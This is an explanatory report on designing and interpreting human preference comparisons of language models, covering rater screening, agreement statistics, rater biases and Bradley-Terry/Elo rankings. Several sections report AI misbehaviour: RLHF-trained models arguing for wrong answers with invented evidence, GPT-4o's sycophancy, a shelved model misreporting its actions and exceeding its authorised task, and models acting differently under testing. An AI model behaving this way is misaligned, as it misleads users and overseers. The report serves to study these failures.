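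In Voice Showdown, users could have recognised their current model by its voice, so Gosai and colleagues always gave that model a new voice for the comparison. They also matched the apparent gender of the two voices and delayed the faster model's response until both models were ready.

The developer should assign the left and right positions at random for each comparison, or show every pair in both orders to different raters. Randomising stops a preference for one side from consistently helping one model, though the preference still adds noise. It also lets the developer measure that preference. Arena found a bias towards the left-hand model in the comparisons it placed inside ordinary chats, and added a correction.

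### What the form should ask

A forced choice between two responses produces a winner even when the rater has no preference. Suppose raters are indifferent on 30% of comparisons and prefer model A on 60% of the rest. If they toss a coin when indifferent, A wins 57% of the votes. If they can declare a tie, and each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is also 57%, but the random error is about 17% smaller because there are no coin tosses.

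Without a tie option, raters who have no preference may pick the longer response or the one on the left rather than choosing at random. A tie option lets them report that they have no preference, but it also gives raters an easy way to avoid reading carefully. Developers can watch for raters who declare far more ties than others do on similar material.

Splitting ties into "both good" and "both bad", as Showdown does, records whether the tied responses were acceptable. A graded preference, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", records how strongly the rater preferred one response. However, raters may interpret these grades differently, which brings back some of the inconsistency that simple comparisons avoid.

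A skip button can bias the results. Showdown offers it before the responses appear, so users can't skip because of what the models wrote. Arena discards battles inside ordinary chats if the user votes to skip, which leaves only votes for one model or the other. If people mostly skip when the responses are equally good, the remaining votes will exaggerate the gap between the models.

A single overall question lets raters weigh everything that matters to them, but the answers don't show why a model lost. Separate questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harm can help, if raters can answer them. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked raters at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, to judge texts on ten criteria. In interviews afterwards, 45% said they found it hard to decide whether a text was honest. Raters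 also had trouble separating criteria such as readability and fluency.

Asking for the overall preference before the reasons is usually better, so that the list of reasons doesn't influence the vote. GDPval's experts wrote justifications, which the researchers sorted by cause. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gosai and colleagues asked users who compared spoken responses to tick whether the loser had misheard, given an insufficient answer or sounded worse.

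A pairwise choice alone is not enough to assess truthfulness or harm. Raters can judge truthfulness only if they have enough time and sources to check the claims. For harm, they should give a separate yes or no for each response, like the safety labels that Meta collected. The instructions must also include a rule for responses that are helpful but risky, or each rater will settle the conflict differently.

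### Choosing and checking the raters

Site users have real needs and cost little per vote, but the developer doesn't choose them. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, criticises other public leaderboards for relying on hobbyists, but the voters on Scale AI's Showdown aren't a cross-section of the public either. They all come from the company's network of contributors, and Scale reports that 88.6% have a college degree and that their median age is 31. Scale verifies its users and allows one account per person. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking.

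Crowd workers are easier to recruit in a chosen language or country, and they can rate prompts that volunteers would skip. But they may miss errors in specialised work, such as a wrong tax calculation. GDPval required its experts to have at least four years' experience in the occupation, and they had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz after training. An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which the researchers valued at $86 using median wages. At that rate, one model's 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000, though graders probably work faster when they return to a task.

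A qualification test should cover the skill the comparison needs. Popp and colleagues required upper-intermediate English because their texts were technical, and checked it with a 25-question test. For factual prompts, a developer could instead give applicants responses with known errors and see how many they find.

To catch careless raters during the work, developers can mix in check items, which are comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct response beside one about a different subject. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, someone guessing at random passes about 5% of the time, while a careful rater who gets one item in twenty wrong passes about 99% of the time. The answers must be beyond dispute. If the "right" answer is only the developer's preference, the checks will remove people with different tastes and make the remaining raters agree more than users would.

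Pay affects how carefully people read. Paying per comparison rewards speed, while paying by the hour removes that incentive but costs more when people work slowly. Showdown doesn't pay for votes, but Gu said in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that contributors see free access to leading models as a perk. Volunteers have less financial reason to rush, but their votes represent only the people who chose to take part.

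A minimum time can catch raters who vote before they could have read both responses. Voice Showdown requires users to listen to at least three seconds of each response, which rules out only the most careless votes. A strict maximum is riskier because it encourages skimming. Long sessions can also encourage skimming. Raters who compared pairs in the Fraunhofer study spent an average of 61 minutes on 28 pairs with ten criteria each, or about 13 seconds per judgement including reading time, and some admitted to skimming.

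Raters who paste the task into a chatbot are a particular problem when the votes are meant to check an AI judge. Suppose people's own votes agree with the judge 70% of the time, but a fifth of all votes are copied from the judge. Measured agreement rises to 76%, which overstates how well the judge matches people. A developer can forbid the practice, disable copying, ask for short reasons or supervise some sessions in person, as the Fraunhofer team did. It can also look for raters who agree with the AI judge much more than they agree with other people. This pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove copying, since some people may share the judge's preferences.

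### How many raters per comparison

With a fixed budget of votes, a developer can ask one person about each of many prompts or several people about each of fewer prompts. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $k$ the number of raters per prompt, $\sigma_p^2$ the variation between prompts and $\sigma_r^2$ the variation between raters on the same prompt. The variance of the average win rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk}$$

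With the total number of votes $nk$ fixed, using more prompts reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If two models are evenly matched and raters agree with each other 70% of the time, the variances in the two terms are 0.10 and 0.15. One vote on each of 900 prompts then gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for three votes on each of 300 prompts.

One rater per prompt is therefore best for estimating a win rate, as long as prompts are easy to get. But the developer can't measure agreement unless at least two people judge some of the comparisons. A sensible compromise is to collect one vote on most prompts and have more than one person judge a random sample.

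### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same response. Some of that agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall preferences but voted independently. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons between models A and B:

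| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rater 1 chose A | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 15 | 25 |

The two raters agreed on 70 of the 100 comparisons, so $p_o = 0.70$. Each chose A 60% of the time, so $p_e = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. Kappa is therefore $0.18 / 0.48$, or about 0.38.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree often. If both raters choose A 90% of the time and agree on 82% of comparisons, chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. They agree that A is usually better, but not on which prompts B wins. If the same votes are instead coded as "left" or "right", chance agreement falls to about 50% and kappa rises to 0.64, provided A appeared on each side half the time and both raters saw the same layout. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the votes were coded.

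### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, using GPT-5, and compared it with the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader chose a win and the other a tie, their agreement was 0.5. Agreement was 71% among the experts and 66% between the automated grader and the experts.

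The grader looks close to human level, but the measure doesn't correct for chance. Two graders who picked win, tie and loss at random and equally often would score about 56%. On that assumption, the five-point gap is about a third of the experts' agreement above chance. The true chance level depends on how often each verdict occurred, and is higher for weak models. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so independent graders with that win rate would agree about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the less capable models.

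The grader also agreed less with the experts when judging strong OpenAI models, the ones most like itself. It couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access. OpenAI still recommends using human experts and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

*GDPval*'s tasks have since been used to test other judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its judge, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. This is close to the experts' 71%, but the study counted a win and a tie as the same verdict, so the two figures measure different things. With only 32 comparisons, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%.

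### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement between raters may come from carelessness, unclear instructions, responses that are almost equally good, or real differences in taste. If half the raters always prefer the shorter response and half always prefer the longer one, two raters chosen at random will agree only half the time, even if they all vote carefully.

To tell whether raters disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ, a developer can show them some of the same comparisons again a few days later, with the sides swapped. Careless raters will often contradict themselves, while those with firm tastes will repeat their choices. GDPval's experts were well qualified and spent over an hour on each comparison, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason their agreement was only 71%.

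When raters' tastes differ, removing those in the minority would improve agreement but make the result less representative. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that a single ranking can systematically misrepresent users who want different behaviour from a model. A developer can report results by group instead, if it recorded which groups its raters belong to. In Showdown's early data, Gu found that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50 but tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30.

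### Whether the method changes the ranking

The Fraunhofer study tested how much the form itself matters. Popp and colleagues generated 20 responses with each of four models and kept one of the best and one of the worst from each. Four groups of five people then judged the same eight texts, each group using a different method:

- comparing every pair of texts
- picking the best and worst of four texts
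- answering yes or no to whether a text met each criterion
- rating each text on a five-point scale.

The other two of the six methods were written comments and interviews, which gathered explanations and didn't produce rankings.

All four ranking methods put GPT-4 first overall and Mistral 7B last. Pairwise comparison ranked Luminous Base above Llama 2, while the other three methods put Llama 2 second. The correlations in the paper suggest larger differences between the methods, including no correlation between pairwise comparison and best-worst choices. That is hard to reconcile with the rankings described in its text, where those two methods differ only in the order of Luminous Base and Llama 2.

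GPT-4 ranked first because it was consistent. Its worst text was better than the other models' worst, although their best texts beat its best. If the researchers had shown raters only each model's best response, GPT-4 would probably have lost first place. The choice of responses could therefore have changed the winner in this study, whereas the choice of form did not.

Five people per method is too few to rank models reliably, as Popp and colleagues acknowledge. Each method also had different raters, so some of the differences in results may come from the raters rather than the form. The study is better evidence of what raters find tiring or confusing.

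The researchers estimated that comparing the four models properly would cost about €169 if people rated texts one at a time on the five-point scale, and €3,673 with pairwise comparison. However, in their pairwise version raters judged all 28 pairs on ten criteria, whereas voters normally answer one question about one pair. The estimates also depend on differences measured with only five people per group. For a handful of texts and many criteria, rating them one at a time may well be the better choice.

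### What a report should state

A reader needs the following details to judge a human comparison or repeat it:

- The exact version of each model, the dates of the test, and the settings, tools and system prompts each model received.
- The source and number of the prompts, how the developer selected them, and whether any had served in screening or training.
- The number of responses per prompt, any selection among them, and who wrote the earlier turns in a conversation.
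- How the developer hid the models' identities and assigned the sides, and which comparisons it removed or edited.
- The full instructions and questions, the available verdicts, and how ties, skips and "both bad" votes counted.
- Who the raters were, how the developer recruited and tested them, what they earned and how long they took.
- The rules on using chatbots and how the developer enforced them.
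- The number of votes for each pair of models, the number of raters per comparison, and how many votes the developer discarded and why.
- Agreement between raters, with the formula, the coding of the votes and the number of repeated comparisons behind it.
- Who paid for the evaluation, and whether they also built one of the models or the automatic scorer under test.

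## What human raters misjudge or cannot see

Even a carefully run comparison can favour the worse model. Raters may reward features that don't improve a response, or accept false claims because they lack the time or means to check them. Giving raters more time can help them check claims, but it won't reveal faults that never appear in the pair of responses they are comparing.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

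*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with hidden instructions, including one to sound cautious and uncertain and one to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

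| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' order is the exact reverse of the researchers'. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. (These figures leave out responses that refused the request.)

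The researchers sampled about 60 responses in each of five styles, so the rates of 12.5% and 24.6% come from roughly 6 and 14 faulty responses. These counts are too small to be sure that assertive responses contained more errors. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much larger, although the researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

A separate group of crowdworkers rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, but this doesn't show that a confident tone raised the ratings, because good responses may also seem more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Raters saw two responses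 at a time but scored each one separately, so pairwise votes might weigh the errors somewhat differently.

These models are now several generations old, but newer studies have found related problems. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's response to it. The responses included indirect corrections and ones that mixed correction with agreement, and most forms of correction did not reliably show readers that the statement was false. The experiment measured beliefs rather than votes, but a rater who doesn't notice a correction can't give the model credit for it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about confidence to multiple languages.

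### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer responses until the responses began to repeat themselves. Later evidence suggests the effect is modest. Annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, tended to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when the difference was large, but neither tendency was strong. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the responses people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected.

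A small bias can matter when models are close. If length alone gives a model 51% of the votes against an equally good rival, the model gains about 7 points on Arena's scale, nearly half the gap between first and tenth place in the early September table.

Formatting is hard to separate from quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public arena, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident or more conversational responses, or ones with more emojis. It adds that some users may not read both responses, and that faster responses may seem more reliable.

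*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from that arena, covering 116 models. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the study estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together. Many of the associations overlapped. Bold text and variety of vocabulary had the most stable association with the votes.

An association like this could arise because better models also format their answers differently, or because bold text helps readers find what they need. A direct test would show people the same content with and without formatting. In a small test of this kind in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people judged 30 pairs of formatted and plain responses and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. If they had no preference, chance would produce a result at least that high nearly one time in five.

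Raters may have a good reason to prefer formatted responses if formatting helps them find information, so even a clear preference for it doesn't prove bias. A developer can test this by measuring how quickly and accurately people find information in each version. The developer can also adjust a ranking statistically for length and formatting, but still has to decide whether users would want that adjustment.

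### Agreement with the user

People also tend to prefer responses that agree with them. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which responses that matched a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings. Training a model to raise those ratings could make it less truthful.

The review also covers a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. The validation also affected how participants judged responsibility and whether they intended to repair the situation. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, training five models to sound warmer increased their factual errors and made them affirm more false beliefs.

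This bias is probably strongest when raters vote on responses to their own prompts, as they do on Arena. Contractors have less reason to enjoy praise meant for a stranger, so using them could reduce the bias, but they also know less about what the prompt writer wanted.

Raters do not always prefer responses with friendly or human-like features. The review cites an earlier study by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers preferred less human-like text in many settings.

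### Wrong answers that raters accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether raters could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

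For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against one of two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

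| Task and training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Incorrect judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

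Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

The raters put in at least as much effort with the trained model. Programmers spent slightly longer on its code (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the raters' tests. In the reading task, it argued more convincingly for wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence.

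Raters also had only three minutes for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters couldn't read the whole source, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument. The result therefore applies best to votes people cast without checking the material, which is common on public leaderboards.

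### The dispute over that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in how the reading models were trained. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model often couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except a convincing argument.

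Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward model based on Arena votes, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original setup had produced no improvement. When they reintroduced the problems with missing information but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

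The replicators repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the programming code cut off about a third of the problems, but did not test how much this affected the result. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators also lack full information. But the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and did not mention the cut passages.

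The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the evidence about raters much less, since they did accept more wrong answers after the models were trained this way. Chandna and colleagues themselves agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Raters can prefer a less accurate model if they accept its wrong answers more often. Suppose they approve 80% of the correct answers from both models A and B, but 47% of A's wrong answers and 70% of B's. If A is right 70% of the time and B is right 60% of the time, raters will approve about 70% of A's answers and 76% of B's.

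Wen and colleagues asked raters to judge one answer at a time. Pairwise comparison gives raters some extra help, because when two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But raters can't tell which one from the conflict alone, and if both models make the same mistake, their answers won't conflict.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

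The update's training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the model. OpenAI's automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used for launch decisions specifically measured sycophancy.

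Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive test results, and it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The training and the A/B test both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training makes a model more agreeable and users reward agreement, the ratings will improve whether or not the model has become more useful. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model was encouraging them to do something harmful. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

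### Faults that don't appear in the responses

Rare harms may not appear in the sample at all. If a model gives a dangerous response to one prompt in 10,000, there is about a 26% chance of seeing at least one in 3,000 comparisons. Even if raters always voted against dangerous responses, the model's expected win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. Hosking and colleagues found harmful content in under 1% of responses, and harm had no measurable effect on overall ratings in their regression. Raters saw too little harm for it to affect the scores, so this result doesn't show that they considered it unimportant.

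An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. During a long task, it might open files it had no permission to use and not mention this in its final message. A rater who sees only the finished work and that message may prefer this agent to one that followed the rules.

OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence in September 2026 when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

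Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, which might have won it votes. Both articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report, and neither gives test scores or user preferences, so we can't tell whether people would have preferred the model. But a vote on its finished work would have been a poor way to detect the faults that led OpenAI to shelve it.

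A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Raters see only the responses the model gave during the comparison, so they can't know whether it would act the same way elsewhere. Comparisons inside ordinary conversations reduce this problem because the prompts come from real users. These comparisons still don't show how the model behaves when it has access to a company's computers and detects no monitoring.

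### Whose preferences the votes record

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) studied group differences in HUMAINE, an evaluation run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The study divided 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country.

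Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. Participants then chose a model or declared a tie on five questions, including which model was better overall. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and group differences, then weighted the results to match census data.

Rankings varied most with raters' age. Across age groups, a model's rank among the 28 differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 across political affiliations and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among the older group in both countries.

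These changes in rank can exaggerate differences in preference. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move one several places. However, noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered more than ethnicity or politics, because the groups all had roughly similar numbers of comparisons, from 1,848 to 2,636.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculated how often two groups of Arena voters preferred different models in the same pair and found substantial differences.

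A single ranking that combines votes from different groups depends on how many votes each group supplies. Suppose younger people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while older people prefer it 45% of the time. Model A wins 57% of the votes if 80% of the voters are young, but only 49.5% if 30% are. Both results are accurate for their own sample, and collecting more votes from the same mix in each sample will not remove the difference.

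Weighting by census data suits a product for the general public, but a company building a tool for retired people should give older voters more weight. HUMAINE's weights cover only two countries and three characteristics, so its ranking may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Choosing one winner from their votes presents the same difficulty.

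### What better raters and questions can fix

Expert raters are less helpful if they don't have time to use their knowledge. Wen's raters had relevant experience and still accepted many wrong answers. Experts can also notice problems that a fixed set of questions doesn't cover, as OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o, but this helps only if the developer is willing to act on their concerns.

More time could help raters a lot on questions that people can settle from the available material. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. For programming, people without time limits wrote an average of 34 tests per problem, far more than the raters wrote in ten minutes. But such checking is expensive, and it can't reveal a model's hidden actions or its behaviour in other situations.

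Fact-checking tools don't help much unless raters have time to use them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but they still missed most of the errors. The workers received £0.60 to check two responses for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. A developer would probably learn more by paying for thorough checks of a smaller sample and reporting the error rate alongside the win rate.

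Asking raters a separate question about harm helps compare models only if their responses differ visibly in safety. In HUMAINE, 65% of answers to the question about trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the question about the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely tested their safety. They recommend using specialised scenarios to test it. For example, a developer worried about dangerous medical advice should include prompts likely to produce it.

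Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully isolate it either. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response written for a different prompt, the raters marked it as less factually accurate, even though the prompt had no bearing on whether its claims were true. Their poor opinion of the response seems to have affected their answers about its facts. Asking about errors also made the overall ratings more closely related to the errors listed on the form, which is useful if a developer wants raters to consider those errors.

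### When preference is itself the goal

For many uses, no standard is better than the user's preference. If someone asks for a bedtime story and prefers the longer of two, it would be odd to call that a length bias. The same applies to tone, layout and the amount of detail in an explanation, provided the raters resemble the people who will use the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in HUMAINE but only 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks. Petrova and colleagues see this as evidence that benchmarks don't measure some qualities people care about. It could also mean that participants failed to notice technical mistakes, and the two ranks alone don't show which explanation is right. About 72% of HUMAINE's conversations involved looking for information, where users presumably care about accuracy as well as style.

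The argument for relying on preference is much weaker when a vote depends on a false belief. A person who chooses the more confident of two answers about a medicine still wants the correct dose, and would probably change their vote if they learned that the answer was wrong. A developer can test this by giving some raters a reliable fact-check and asking them to choose again. If their choices change, the original votes were a poor guide to what they wanted.

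Users may still vote for a flattering response after the facts are corrected, because they can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. The concern is then what happens after the conversation, such as a user acting on bad advice. Asking users again a few weeks later could reveal some regrets, but it would miss harm to others and harm the users never notice.

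## Turning votes into scores and ranks

The simplest way to rank models from votes is to list their win rates. This works when every model has faced the same opponents equally often. Take three models, A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair:

| Comparison | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 55 | 45 |
| A against C | 66 | 34 |

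A won 126 of its 200 comparisons (63%), B won 95 (47.5%) and C won 79 (39.5%), so the order is A, B, C.

Different opponents can reverse that order. If A had met only a stronger model, D, and won 40% of the time, while B had met only C and won 55%, B would have the higher win rate. Yet A wins 60% of its direct comparisons with B. Arena's early votes had this problem because Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed voters more pairs of similar strength, whose results were the least certain. Strong models therefore met strong opponents unusually often, which lowered their win rates.

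*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring every model's win rate against one fixed baseline. That makes the rates comparable, but if the baseline is so weak that every candidate wins about 97% of the time, the candidates are hard to tell apart. The method also ignores votes between candidates.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes by accounting for each opponent's strength. It can be derived by assuming that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A beat B at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B beat C at odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.22, so A should beat C at odds of about 1.83, a win rate of 64.7%. Voters chose A over C 66% of the time, which is close.

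For odds to multiply along every possible chain, each model $i$ must have a positive number $\pi_i$ such that its odds of beating model $j$ are $\pi_i/\pi_j$. Writing $\pi_i$ as $e^{s_i}$ gives the usual form:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the single number that Bradley–Terry gives model $i$ as its strength. Reward models are based on the same formula but score individual responses instead of whole models. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes, the formula can predict a result between two models that haven't been compared directly, because both have been compared with other models.

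### Fitting the strengths

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$. The probability of all the recorded votes, called the likelihood, is

$$L(s) = \prod_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}\right)^{w_{ij}}$$

The fitted strengths are the ones that make $L$ as large as possible. Adding the same number to every strength leaves $L$ unchanged, so there is no single best set until the developer fixes one strength, usually at zero. Setting the derivative of $\log L$ to zero gives a condition for each model:

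$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair. The left side is the number of comparisons the model won, and the right side is the number it should have won given the strengths.

To solve these equations, a computer can start with every strength at zero, which predicts 100 wins for each model. A won 26 more than that, B won 5 fewer and C won 21 fewer. The computer raises A's strength, lowers the other two and recalculates, repeating these steps until the predictions match the actual totals. In practice, developers use standard logistic regression software. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of votes on models that can read images, represents each vote as a row with 1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all the others.

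With C fixed at zero, A's strength is 0.643 and B's is 0.219.

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 60% | 60.5% |
| B against C | 55% | 55.5% |
| A against C | 66% | 65.5% |

The model fits three win rates with only two free strengths, so its predictions can't all be exact. The fit spreads the small inconsistency over all three pairs.

Some sets of votes have no unique, finite solution. If a model wins every comparison, raising its estimated strength always improves the fit, so its best strength is infinite. If no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, the votes can't show how the two groups compare.

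### What a gap in points means

Arena multiplies the strengths by $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. Its early code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), used 1000 as the starting point. The multiplier comes from chess, where a 400-point difference means ten-to-one odds. On this scale, A is 112 points above C, and B is 38 above C.

| Gap (points) | Stronger model's expected win rate |
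|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 15 | 52.2% |
| 70 | 59.9% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Large scores can make small differences look important. A 15-point gap is worth about two extra wins in every 100 comparisons.

The score also ignores how badly a model loses, so a disastrous response counts as one lost comparison, just as a slightly worse one does. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, added long random strings to 5% of some models' texts. Most of these models fell towards the bottom when ranked by two measures of distance from a correct text, but the Bradley–Terry ranking hardly changed. The comparisons came from an automatic metric rather than people, but the arithmetic is the same with votes.

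### Elo and the order of the votes

Arena originally used Elo, the rating system from chess, which updates two ratings after every game. If A's rating is $R_A$ and its opponent's is $R_B$, the new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\left(S - \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The fraction is A's expected result, and $K$ sets how far one game can move the rating. The opponent loses whatever A gains.

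Because each update starts from the latest ratings, recent votes count for more. In an example with only the 100 votes between A and B, both models start at 1000 and $K$ is 32. If A's 60 wins all come first, B finishes about 400 points ahead. If B's 40 wins all come first, A finishes nearly 500 points ahead. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the same votes puts A 70 points ahead in either order.

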